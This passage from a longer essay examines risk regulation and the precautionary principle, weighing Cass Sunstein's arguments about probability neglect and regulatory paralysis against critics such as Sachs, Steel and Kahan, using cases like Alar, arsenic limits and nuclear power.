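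But clean samples from Love Canal don't show that other dumps are safe. The health studies that found nothing unusual among its residents don't prove that Love Canal itself was safe either, because with fewer than a thousand relocated families to follow, researchers could easily miss a doubling of a rare cancer.

Better figures exist for the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, extrapolated from unfinished tests on rodents and estimated that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* publicised the claim. Many schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether it was safer to take apple juice to a toxic waste dump than to pour it down the drain. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000. Washington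 State's apple industry lost at least $125 million in six months.

Regulators may have been right to act on Alar even though the panic was out of proportion. The Council's estimate implied between 4,700 and 6,200 cancers, while the EPA's later figure implied about 80 to 100 among the same children. If a quarter of those 80 to 100 were fatal, preventing them would be worth at least $200 million at $10 million per statistical life, which might well exceed the cost of growing apples without Alar. A United Nations panel thought even the EPA's figure was too high and concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. The case for calling the withdrawal itself an overreaction depends on the panel being right.

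### Airport security and terrorism

Terrorism is a harder case because nobody can measure the chance of the next attack. After a TWA airliner crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people aboard, a White House commission took 45 days to propose new safeguards against terrorism. President Clinton signed most of them into law, although none of the wreckage pointed to a bomb or a missile. Kuran and Sunstein doubted that the measures would save any lives. The measures cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. At $10 million per life, they would have had to prevent 40 deaths a year to justify that cost, or roughly one bombing as deadly as the crash every six years.

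Two years after Kuran and Sunstein's article appeared, hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. The new safeguards didn't stop them, so Kuran and Sunstein may have been right about the safeguards' value. But past attacks were clearly a poor guide to how many people the next one might kill.

In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) argues that terrorists have a working knowledge of probability neglect, since they can produce fear far greater than the expected harm. One of his examples is the anthrax scare of October 2001, when contaminated letters killed a handful of people and the government spent heavily on protection. He calls the response disproportionate, but he also grants that extensive precautions were appropriate because nobody knew the probability of a major outbreak. These views are hard to reconcile, because judging a response disproportionate requires some estimate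 of the risk, and counting the deaths afterwards doesn't supply one.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein consider spending on airline security disproportionate to the reduction in risk, partly because screeners have failed to find weapons in numerous tests. Those failures may only show that the screening was bad. A precaution that raises a person's own chance of dying is better evidence of overreaction. Long security queues may lead people to drive instead of fly, and driving is much more dangerous. When a sniper was shooting people around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein think this almost certainly increased their risk of death. They do not count the lives lost in these ways. A driver might also still prefer the larger risk if it spared him enough dread.

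### Judges, specialists and cost-benefit review

Sunstein wants institutions that keep public fear from directly shaping the law, and he sees the beginnings of one in court rulings. In a 1980 case, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration argued that it could regulate a substance simply because it caused cancer. The Supreme Court required the agency to show a "significant" risk, and suggested that a one in a billion chance of cancer would not qualify but one in a thousand might. In 1991, an appeals court struck down the EPA's asbestos rules. By the EPA's figures, banning asbestos shingles would have cost $23 million to $34 million to save 0.32 statistical lives, or $72 million to $106 million per life.

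He would also have Congress leave more decisions to specialists, with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs checking costs and benefits. Kuran and Sunstein would add outside peer review of agencies' evidence, a congressional committee to compare risks, and a public website giving the probability of each risk. They even see merit in state laws that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products, though they concede that these laws might deter reports of real hazards.

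These safeguards are meant to push agencies towards neglected dangers as well as away from trivial ones. But officials who can resist public pressure can also ignore members of the public who are right, and a cost-benefit review will not catch an error in a probability estimate if all the specialists make the same error.

Some fears persist despite reassurance. People's concern about a small risk tends to rise when they discuss it, even if most of what they hear is comforting. Sunstein argues that such fear is itself a harm, and that a government may regulate to reduce it if the benefits justify the cost. Suppose a million people would each pay $20 to stop worrying about harmless traces of arsenic in their water. A filter that cost $15 million would pass a cost-benefit test even though it prevented no illnesses.

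Sunstein would first try informing people, and he presumes that governments should not regulate in response to baseless fears. But he treats a strong political movement as good evidence that a fear needs attention, which rewards availability entrepreneurs for frightening people. He also warns that regulation can confirm the fear it is meant to calm, as labels on genetically modified food might, and he admits that nobody has worked out how to assign a monetary value to fear.

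### Dangers nobody remembers

The same psychology can lead to too little precaution. People who treat any risk below some threshold as zero will do nothing about it, like the 90% who said they would not wear a seat belt. Ignoring a small risk can be sensible for an individual, since few people would gain much by worrying about a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. But if 200 million people face that chance, about 400 of them will die. Sunstein therefore wants governments to act on such risks even when the public thinks it is safe.

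More people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, but the number then falls steadily as the memory fades. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, written for The New Republic after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Sunstein tried to explain why some people ignore official warnings. Some believe they are unusually immune to serious risks, some remember earlier warnings that came to nothing, and some dismiss the possibility of a disaster because they hate thinking about it. Complacency can also spread through a social group, much as alarm does.

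His solution is to remind people of past disasters, because a vivid outcome will stop them thinking about how unlikely it is. He defends similar tactics in government campaigns against smoking and reckless driving. He thinks these are not objectionable manipulation if the risk is serious and voters can hold the government to account.

Reminders are little help against a disaster that has never happened. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, calls the neglect of rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons". In a 2016 article he attributed it partly to people having no experience that would bring them to mind, and partly to numbness about very large numbers of deaths. The law may also fail to deter companies from causing such catastrophes, since a company couldn't pay for damage on that scale and the courts might not survive to order payment.

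A theory that explains both panic and complacency must also predict which will occur. Sunstein predicts that people will overreact to dangers they can easily picture. But Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that the same facts and the same psychology can lead to either outcome, depending on how the first reports describe the danger. They also say they chose their cases because the cases illustrate the argument well. Cases chosen this way can show that governments sometimes overreact, but not that they overreact more often than they underreact.

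### Possibility as well as probability

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, argued in his 2006 book *Worst Cases* that people should think about what is possible as well as what is probable. He sees this "possibilism" as a supplement to probability estimates and does not consider it irrational. An official who learns that a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of melting down this year still doesn't know whether the local roads have enough capacity for an evacuation.

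Before 1986, US federal rules similarly required agencies to include a worst-case analysis in their environmental impact statements, with some indication of how likely the worst case was. The Reagan administration replaced this requirement with one that made agencies discuss unlikely harms only when real evidence supported them. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 1989, in a case about a development that might have devastated a mule deer herd in Washington State.

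Sunstein defends the new rule as protection against public overreaction. But he accepts that worst-case analysis can make people pay attention to a problem that deserves it, and that it makes sense when nobody can assign probabilities. He and Clarke therefore disagree mainly about cases in which someone can assign them.

In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) is more worried about the risks agencies leave out when they insist on quantifying them. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its impact statements for nuclear facilities because it cannot quantify the risk. Farber calls a policy of ignoring all such harms "literally a recipe for disaster".

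Sunstein claims that the precautionary principle seems helpful because people neglect probability. Its supporters reply that precaution may help correct poor thinking about risk. The legal scholar David Dana argued in 2003 that people give too much weight to the certain, immediate cost of a regulation and too little to an uncertain harm that may come years later. He thinks a precautionary rule would counteract this and also lead to better information about the hazard. This is plausible for a slow and invisible danger. But at Love Canal the public was already giving the possible harm a great deal of weight, so a rule that added more would have made any error worse.

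### Values or mistakes?

In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) object that Sunstein treats the public as "irrational weighers" who get the calculation wrong. In their view, people form beliefs about risk that fit their cultural worldviews. Someone who distrusts big business may readily believe that industrial waste is deadly, and someone who admires enterprise that it is harmless. They argue that this explains differences between individuals, disagreement among experts and the intensity of the political conflict better than Sunstein's account does. If public fears express a view of the ideal society, an official who overrides them with a cost-benefit analysis is overriding that view as well as correcting a factual error.

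Kahan and colleagues do see one good defence of Sunstein's programme, which is that the technical language of costs and benefits may let a divided society regulate risks without openly fighting over whose values the law endorses. Kahan also suggests this defence in a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005).

In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replies that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality (the limits on what people can know and think through), not an alternative to it. People rely on those around them, so different groups develop different fears, as they would if each had its own availability cascade. He had already written that governments should respond to "people's reflective values, not to their blunders". In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answer that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids officials to simply dismiss popular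 perceptions in this way.

How a belief arose does not settle whether it is true. If Alar gives cancer to one child in 250,000, a parent who believes the figure is one in 4,200 is mistaken, whatever her worldview. But she might accept the lower figure and still raise an objection that no toxicologist can refute, which is that companies should not expose children to any risk of cancer to make apples look better.

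The point about experts is more awkward for Sunstein, because if their disagreements also follow their worldviews, delegating decisions to them changes whose values count but doesn't remove values from the decision. He acknowledges that experts have biases, and he and Kuran agree that citizens, not scientists, should judge how much a risk matters. Their argument for delegation works well for estimating how many cancers Alar causes but less well for deciding how much a community should pay to prevent them.

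## Does a strong precautionary principle forbid everything?

A common complaint about precaution is that it costs too much, since a country that guarded against every remote danger would soon be poor. Sunstein accepts this up to a point but finds it odd, because a principle of precaution ought also to require precautions against becoming poor. His main objection is logical. As Sunstein (2010) puts it in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, the strong principle "condemns the very steps that it requires". The argument runs as follows:

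1. The strong principle forbids any step that creates a possible risk of serious harm to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence for the risk is speculative.
2. Regulating an activity creates such a risk.
3. Leaving the activity alone creates such a risk.
4. Every course in between creates such a risk.
5. Therefore the strong principle forbids every course open to the government.

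The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It means that a government can't use this principle to decide which precautions to take, not that precautions are bad. The argument holds even if regulating is less risky than doing nothing, because a plausible possibility of harm from regulating is enough to trigger the strong principle.

### Arsenic, reactors, medicines and crops

In 2001 the American government was deciding whether to cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Sunstein reports that in the worst case the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. The strong principle seems to require the lower limit. But Christine Todd Whitman, then head of the EPA, said that the expense of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close.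 Their customers had to dig wells, and in places where arsenic occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion or more, the well water was worse than what they had been drinking. A stricter limit might therefore expose some people to more arsenic. A compromise limit of 20 parts per billion would leave some of both risks.

A ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a reactor accident but adds to air pollution and global warming if power companies burn more coal instead. Sunstein notes that China built reactors partly to avoid that pollution and warming. He recognised that a country might turn to solar power, but in 2003 he had doubts about its feasibility and expense. Solar power is far cheaper now, so the countervailing risk of a nuclear ban (the risk that the precaution itself creates or leaves in place) depends on where and when a government imposes the ban.

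Long trials of new medicines keep dangerous drugs off the market, but they also delay effective drugs for people who may die waiting. This countervailing risk is known as "drug lag". In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) asks whether it is precautionary "to require extensive premarketing testing, or to do the opposite".

The same problem arises with genetically modified food. Some people fear that modified crops will damage ecosystems or human health. Others expect cheaper and more nutritious food, such as "golden rice", to save many lives in poor countries. Sunstein claims only that a ban might lead to deaths. That is enough for his argument, even if the benefits are uncertain or do not outweigh the risks.

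### Can an expensive rule kill people by making them poorer?

These four cases show that some regulations carry countervailing risks. The argument says that all of them do, and to get that far Sunstein relies on a more contested claim. Richer people tend to be healthier, so a regulation that lowers incomes may cost lives even if it creates no new hazard. Economists have tried to estimate how much regulatory spending leads to one death. Applied to an arsenic rule costing $200 million a year, the three figures that Sunstein and his 2003 article cite give very different results:

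| Spending that leads to one death | Deaths a year from a $200 million rule |
|---|---|
| $7.25 million | About 28 |
| $15 million | About 13 |
| $50 million | 4 |

If the rule saved only five people a year, it would still save slightly more people than it killed under the last estimate, but under the first it would kill more than five times as many as it saved. One study also found that a loss of income does twice as much damage to health among the poorest fifth of the population as among the richest fifth.

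There are good reasons to doubt all of these figures. Illness lowers people's earnings, which explains part of the link between income and health. Money that a water company spends on filters is also income for whoever makes the filters. Paul Portney and Robert Stavins, two economists whom Sunstein cites, thought regulatory costs could damage health in this way but probably did not. Sunstein doesn't endorse any figure and says only that reasonable people believe in the effect. That would be a weak basis for a policy, but it is enough for an argument against a principle that requires action on speculative evidence.

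The argument does not quite establish that every regulation creates a serious risk. Even on the highest estimate of the danger, a rule that cost $50,000 would cause about 0.007 deaths, which would be strange to call a serious harm. Sunstein also approves of "prudent avoidance", meaning cheap steps against possible hazards. The abstract of his 2010 article says that regulation "always" creates risks of its own, while the text says that precautions "almost always" do. The weaker claim is more defensible, and a principle that forbids nearly every expensive regulation as well as nearly every failure to regulate would still be useless for most hard decisions.

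### Paralysis or perverse results?

Other critics had noticed countervailing risks before Sunstein. In 1988 the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that attempts to secure safety can increase danger, partly because they forgo the safety that new technology brings. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's 1995 book *Risk versus Risk* proposed that officials identify the risks a precaution would create, weigh them against the risk it targets, and look for a "risk-superior" option that reduces the total risk. The following year the legal scholar Frank Cross argued that the precautionary principle often harms the health and the environment that its supporters want to protect.

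Sunstein finds much of Cross's argument convincing but makes a different objection. Cross argues that the principle has perverse results, while Sunstein argues that it gives no guidance at all. To show that a nuclear ban is perverse, Cross would have to show that the extra coal burned in place of nuclear power would do more harm than the reactors. Sunstein has to show only that the extra coal might do serious harm. But Cross's objection is harder to escape, because a principle rewritten so that it no longer contradicts itself could still do more harm than good.

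Some of Sunstein's own examples fit Cross's charge better. By one projection, European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in foods such as nuts, would prevent about one death a year in the European Union, where liver cancer killed 33,000 people a year. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the Union by 64%. If the principle supported those limits, it gave bad guidance rather than no guidance. Sunstein would answer that regulators could derive a recommendation from the principle only by ignoring the harm to African farmers.

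Analysts of countervailing risks can be one-sided too. Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz, whom Sachs (2011) cites in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argue that these analysts look for the unintended harms of regulation and overlook its unintended benefits. For example, a rule that cuts carbon dioxide emissions from power stations may also reduce sulphur dioxide and ozone.

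Sunstein also rejects Wildavsky's alternative, a principle of "resilience", which assumes that nature and society can absorb most shocks. Although some ecosystems and societies can, many cannot, so a general presumption in favour of inaction is no better informed than one against it.

### Why the principle still seems to give guidance

Sunstein argues that the strong principle seems useful because people see only some of the risks. He gives five psychological reasons for this, which overlap a good deal.

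One is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it. For this reason, people who own a coffee mug value it more than people who don't. An illness caused by a modified crop would be a loss from the present state. The lives the crop might save are a gain that a ban would prevent, and nobody can point to the people who would have been saved.

A belief that nature is benign reinforces this by making the natural state of things look safe. Most people think natural chemicals are safer than artificial ones, but 85% of toxicologists in one survey disagreed. By one estimate, only 25 of the 1,265 annual cancer deaths from ionising radiation in England were due to human sources.

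The availability heuristic influences which hazards people notice. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 gave Americans a vivid example of what could go wrong at a reactor. France relied heavily on nuclear power but had no comparable accident, which Sunstein thinks partly explains why it had no strong movement for a ban. It is harder to picture how strict nuclear regulation might increase coal use and, as a result, lung disease.

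Probability neglect lets people fixate on one terrible outcome among many unlikely ones. The experimental evidence supports only a modest version of this claim, but Sunstein offers four other explanations, and his paralysis argument doesn't depend on any of these explanations.

Sunstein gives most weight to "system neglect", the failure to see that changing one part of a system affects the others. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a simulated region by choosing policies such as drilling wells or improving the care of cattle. A computer then projected the results over several decades. Many participants, including highly educated ones, caused disasters. For instance, they would add cattle without foreseeing that the animals would overgraze the land.

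Howard Margolis, who studied why experts and the public disagree about risk, described a case from New York City. In 1993, parents demanded that schools remove asbestos, although a child's risk of cancer from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. The parents changed their minds when the work kept schools closed for weeks. Polls from the late 1990s show a similar pattern. Some 59% of Americans supported the Kyoto treaty on global warming, but 52% said they would not support it if it cost the average household an extra $50 a month.

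This evidence shows that people pay too little attention to costs until someone mentions them. Whether it explains the appeal of the precautionary principle is less clear, because none of these studies examined that question. The New York parents discovered an inconvenience, not a competing danger to their children's health. Dörner's successful participants tended to take small, reversible steps, which many supporters of precaution would also recommend.

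A supporter might also deny that treating losses and gains differently is a mistake. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to benefit them. On that view, approving a crop that poisons people is worse than withholding one that would have fed them, even if the numbers are the same. This would justify much of the selectiveness that Sunstein attributes to psychology, but not all of it, since a government that replaces reactors with coal-fired power stations also exposes people to harm.

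### Who has to prove what?

Noah Sachs, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks Sunstein has refuted a caricature of the strong principle. Under Sachs's definition, regulation should presumptively apply when an activity or product poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat. Whoever proposes the activity or product must then overcome the presumption by showing that the risk is acceptable, though not necessarily zero. The legislature decides what counts as acceptable, and could even require the proponent to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

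Sachs points out that American law already works this way in many areas. After a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned more than a hundred people in the 1930s, Congress required review of new drugs, and since 1962 companies have needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling one. The manufacturer has to run the trials and prove that the drug is safe and effective. The agency has three faster procedures to reduce drug lag, and the American pharmaceutical industry has not stopped operating. Pesticides, hazardous waste sites and large sources of air pollution also need approval in advance.

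Laws of this kind can allow for countervailing risks. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on persistent pollutants, bans the insecticide DDT worldwide but makes an exception for countries that register to use it against mosquitoes. This exception addresses a frequent objection from critics of precaution, that banning DDT leads to deaths from malaria. Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, manufacturers must eventually stop selling a substance "of very high concern" unless they obtain an authorisation. One way to obtain it is to show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risks, and applicants must also examine safer substitutes.

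These examples refute the claim that strong precaution is unworkable in practice. They do less to answer the logical argument, because somebody still had to decide how many malaria deaths or delayed medicines to accept, and Sachs's principle gives no method for deciding. Sachs replies that a legislature should settle such details and that a short principle can't be expected to. Sunstein had already conceded that supporters could amend the principle to avoid paralysis, but he thought that doing so would make it increasingly resemble a weighing of costs and benefits.

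A burden of proof affects the outcome whenever evidence is missing, even if both sides agree on how to weigh costs and benefits. Suppose a company sells an untested solvent. If the EPA has to prove that the solvent is dangerous, it stays on the market, and the company has good reason not to investigate. If a precautionary principle instead requires the company to prove that the solvent is acceptably safe, the company must either test it or stop selling it.

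Sachs argues that the opposite rule itself caused paralysis. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" and that it had chosen the least burdensome way to deal with it. In 35 years it restricted only five chemicals under this power and ordered tests on about 200 of the 84,000 in its inventory. Congress removed some of these obstacles in 2016, after Sachs wrote, but the record still shows what can happen when a regulator must analyse every option before it acts.

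Sachs avoids the contradiction mainly by applying the principle to products and activities but not to the laws that restrict them. He gives the example of medical licensing, which protects patients from unqualified doctors but also limits the supply of doctors, and 65 million Americans lived in areas with too few health professionals. Sachs asks whether anyone would call licensing and not licensing equally precautionary. Most people would not, but probably because they have compared the two dangers and think unqualified surgeons are worse. If the licensing law also had to overcome a presumption against serious threats to health, its supporters would have to make that comparison openly.

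Energy is a harder case for Sachs, because reactors and coal-fired power stations both have proponents and pose serious threats. A government that applied his principle would restrict both until their owners showed that the risks were acceptable. If it set the standard so high that neither could meet it, and had no other source of power, hospitals would lose electricity. It therefore has to consider the alternatives when it sets the standard. Sachs has no objection to that, but it means that his principle assigns responsibility for producing evidence, while much of the choice between dangers has to be made on other grounds.

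He also limits its scope. Natural disasters and contagious diseases have no proponent who could bear the burden of proof, and he thinks climate change fits the model poorly. He would leave surgery, skydiving and chainsaws mostly to insurance and the courts, and reserve advance approval for serious threats they cannot handle.

Sachs charges Sunstein with caricature, and he is right that Sunstein took his target from some of the most extreme statements of the principle. Sunstein himself wrote that nobody might ultimately be willing to hold the strongest versions. But not all of those statements are obscure. The United Nations World Charter for Nature holds that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Read literally, that is at least as demanding as anything Sunstein attacks.

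### Thresholds of evidence and harm

Another way to escape the argument is to limit what triggers the principle. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, answer the charge that it is "absolutist" by proposing that it apply only when the scientific evidence reaches a specified level. They would also consider a *de minimis* rule, under which regulators ignore sufficiently small risks. The philosopher Neil Manson (2002) divides any precautionary principle into a condition about the damage, a condition about the evidence linking it to an activity, and a remedy. Such limits belong in the first two parts, and Sunstein's version sets both about as low as they can go.

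According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall accuses Sunstein of tacitly assuming that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. The first accusation is nearly right, although Sunstein does require some scientific plausibility. The second is unfair because Sunstein's argument, as he states it, would still hold if one risk were a thousand times the other. Unequal risks help a defender of the principle only if the principle permits comparing them. Randall thinks it should, and that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat.

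Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, offers a more exact repair. He requires that the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution not also recommend against it. An official first decides how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, to justify a precaution. She then applies the same conditions to the harms that the proposed precaution might cause. If those harms meet the conditions, she looks for another precaution.

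Suppose the principle applies only where scientists can estimate the harm and the estimate could reach 50 deaths a year. Arsenic at the old limit qualifies, because the worst estimate was over 100 deaths. The danger from households switching to private wells does not, because, as Sachs observes, nobody could say how many would switch or how ill they would become. The income effect doesn't qualify either, since the highest estimate is about 28 deaths. The principle therefore supports the stricter limit and provides no grounds against it.

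By contrast, a ban on nuclear power would fail Steel's test if it led to enough extra coal burning to kill 50 people a year, however dangerous the reactors are. Stricter reactor safety rules or a gradual move to solar power might pass. The official can get this guidance without knowing the probability of a meltdown.

The repair has drawbacks. The arsenic result depends on the number 50, and at 20 the income effect could block the stricter limit again. The principle does not specify which number to choose. Requiring good evidence can also bring back the problem that precaution was supposed to solve, because a hazard such as asbestos may fail the test for years while people fall ill. Requiring an estimate on both sides gives more weight to whichever danger scientists have studied more, which in the arsenic case was the arsenic in the public supply. Sometimes every option will cross the threshold,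 and the official will still have to compare the dangers.

In a separate answer to Cross, Sandin and colleagues argue that precaution increases risk only when someone frames the decision too narrowly, and that the same is true of other decision rules. This is a good point, since a cost-benefit analyst who leaves the effects of coal out of a study of nuclear power will also get the wrong answer. But cost-benefit analysis at least requires her to look for those effects, while a principle about threats from an activity can easily lead people to look only at that activity.

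Martin Peterson, a member of that team, later became a critic. According to *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, he argued in an influential paper that no precautionary principle can serve as a rule for choosing actions, because it conflicts with well-established requirements of rational choice. In his view, it can at most guide beliefs. This argument does not concern countervailing risks, so Steel's test does not answer it. Randall objects that Peterson assumes people can list all the outcomes, rank them, and judge which are more likely. Ordinary risk analysis works well under roughly those conditions, but supporters of precaution mostly have other conditions in mind.

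### How often is precaution a false alarm?

Even a coherent principle would do harm if most of the alarms that triggered it were false. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms in a review published by the European Environment Agency in 2013. They concluded that in only four cases had regulators acted against a hazard that turned out not to justify it: an expected swine flu epidemic in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a blight of maize. Most of the others were real risks, were still unresolved, or had never led to regulation.

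Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but this doesn't measure how often precaution goes wrong, because Hansen and Tickner started from cases that somebody had already called false alarms rather than from a representative list of precautionary measures. The figure shows that many of the critics' favourite examples are poor ones, but it doesn't count mistaken regulations that nobody has complained about. Hazards that scientists stopped studying after a ban may also stay in the unresolved category for good. Both reviewers also defend precaution, and deciding whether a risk was "real" leaves a lot of room for judgement.

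The evidence on the other side has the same weakness. In 2001 the agency had published a collection of cases, including asbestos and mad cow disease, in which governments acted too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it as showing that the harms of regulating and not regulating are typically unequal. The cases show that waiting for proof can be disastrous. But the agency chose them because the warnings had been right, so they can't show how often warnings are right.

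Hansen and Tickner had also replied directly to Graham and Wiener in 2008. As Sachs reports, they argued that many supposed countervailing risks were hypothetical or never appeared, or that regulators had dealt with them adequately. If so, critics have exaggerated how often precautions backfire. That would weaken Cross's argument, which depends on actual harms, but not Sunstein's charge of incoherence, because possible harms are enough to support it.

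### Which versions survive?

The paralysis argument is a good test of a precautionary principle, and the versions that people have proposed do not all fail it.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Any possible harm, on speculative evidence, is enough to forbid a step | Defeated, if "step" includes what governments do |
| The same rule, applied only to private activities or new technology | Coherent, but needs a reason to ignore the harms of regulation |
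| Wingspread Statement | Open to the argument if any threat counts, though its call to examine all alternatives offers a way out |
| Sachs's burden of proof for serious threats | Survives, but depends on the standard that the legislature sets |
| Steel's test with thresholds of harm and evidence | Survives, but may reject every option in some cases |
| Rio Declaration | Survives, because it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay |

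Sunstein uses the French constitution to show that the same text can be read as a weak or a strong precautionary principle. Since 2005 it has required public authorities to take "provisional and proportionate" measures where scientifically uncertain damage could seriously and irreversibly affect the environment. If "proportionate" lets officials consider the cost of a measure and the risks it creates, the clause is a sensible instruction to be careful. If they must act against any possibility of such damage without weighing those costs and risks, the clause would have obstructed the introduction of the motor car, and it would now count against both nuclear power and the coal that might replace it.

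Sunstein regards the versions of the principle that most easily survive this objection as close to truisms. Steel disagrees, at least about the weakest. He reads the Rio type of principle as a constraint that excludes any decision rule that would leave a government inactive merely because it is uncertain. A regulator would violate this constraint by insisting on a full cost-benefit analysis before acting when the analysis requires probabilities that nobody has. The long delays over asbestos suggest that the constraint is not as trivial as it sounds.

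Restricting the principle to catastrophes is not enough to save it. Manson pointed out that if the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies any remedy, the same reasoning can rule out the remedy. A treaty to cut carbon emissions might conceivably cause an economic depression that ends in nuclear war. Anyone who defends special precautions against catastrophe, as Sunstein does, therefore has to say which catastrophes are credible enough to count and apply the same standard to catastrophes that the precautions could cause.

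## When is extra precaution against catastrophe worth its cost?

To avoid the paralysis, Sunstein reserves special precautions for catastrophes and asks whether each precaution is worth its cost. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for treating catastrophes differently. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. And regulators sometimes have no probabilities to work with, in which case the argument relies on maximin. When someone can estimate the probability at least roughly, Sunstein offers several versions of the principle that differ in how much a government should spend.

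### One expected death

Sunstein's test case is a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths. A chemical plant upwind of a city might pose such a risk. The expected loss is 0.00001 × 100,000 = 1 death, or $10 million using a round figure for the value of a statistical life. Under the mildest version of the principle, regulators should spend up to that sum if doing so would remove the danger. This version justifies no spending beyond the expected loss, but it corrects the mistake of treating a 1 in 100,000 chance as zero.

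*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses Sunstein's thought experiment about three environmental problems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. The expected loss is 200 lives in each case. Sunstein would give priority to the threat to 200 million people, but he worries that in practice it would often come last.

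He would put it first because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population at the time, is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. The survivors would have lost most of the people who grow their food and treat their illnesses. This is the version of the principle that counts social disruption. If an accident at the plant also wrecked the city's hospitals and employers, and that damage was as bad as another 50,000 deaths, the expected loss would rise to 1.5 deaths, or $15 million.

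Losing several people at once is not always worse than losing them separately. The American president and vice president fly separately because losing both at once would be worse for the country than losing them at different times. But Rheinberger and Treich also cite the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective. If they split up, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that they all survive and a one in four chance that they all die, leaving none of them to grieve. The expected number of deaths is one either way. An analyst therefore has to estimate the disruption caused by deaths case by case and can't assume that it grows with their number.

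### Paying a premium

A more demanding version adds a premium for risk aversion. A homeowner with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a $400,000 house has an expected loss of $400. She may sensibly pay $500 for insurance, but she wouldn't pay $40,000. Similarly, a government might pay 20% more than the expected loss, or $18 million, to remove the danger from the plant. This version limits the premium, whereas under maximin the government would pay almost anything.

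| What the regulator does | Added | Most it would spend |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the expected deaths | | $10 million |
| Counts disruption as bad as 50,000 more deaths | $5 million | $15 million |
| Pays a 20% premium for risk aversion | $3 million | $18 million |
| Corrects for political delay | Nothing | $18 million |

The 50,000 and the 20% are both invented, and the 20% premium is harder to defend. If the government spent the extra $3 million elsewhere, at $10 million per life, it would save 0.3 lives in expectation. Paying the premium therefore means accepting slightly more expected deaths in return for a smaller chance of a mass loss. The analogy with insurance only partly supports this. A government that regulates hundreds of small, unrelated hazards has little reason to pay a premium on any of them, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out, as they do for an insurance company.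 The case for a premium is stronger when a disaster would hit the whole country at once, because there would be nobody to share the loss.

Most people don't seem to want this premium when other people's lives are at stake. Rheinberger and Treich tabulated 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between social risks, such as a certain loss of some lives and a gamble with a larger possible loss. In 13, people leaned towards the more catastrophic option, in three they leaned away from it, and three were mixed. One of the 13 came from Sunstein's own survey, which involved up to 200 million deaths.

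These were hypothetical choices, mostly about fewer than 1,000 lives, and changing the wording can reverse them. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% chose the gamble when the question described deaths, and 72% chose the certain outcome when it described lives saved. People may also gamble simply because they dislike condemning anyone to certain death. Even so, the findings pose a problem for the insurance argument, which is based on what people would choose to pay. They are less of a problem for the argument from disruption, since a collapse of public order causes harm whether or not survey respondents foresaw it.

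Political delay is a reason for a rule that makes officials act or explain why they haven't, not for raising the estimated value of removing a danger. If removing it is worth $18 million, it is still worth that when the mayor responsible faces an election next year. Raising the figure as well, to make up for her reluctance, would count the same problem twice. Some delay is defensible in any case. Economists discount future benefits, and at 3% a year a benefit of $10 million that arrives in 40 years is worth about $3.1 million today.

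### Keeping a choice open

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes a companion principle for irreversible harm. When regulators know little about the size or likelihood of such a harm, he thinks they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. Since the 1970s, economists have studied option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It can justify waiting even when acting at once has a good expected value.

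Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new product. Launching it now yields 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is harmful, and nobody can undo the harm. A year's wait costs 5 of the benefit and reveals which is true. If p is the chance of harm, the two choices have these expected values:

- Launch now: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
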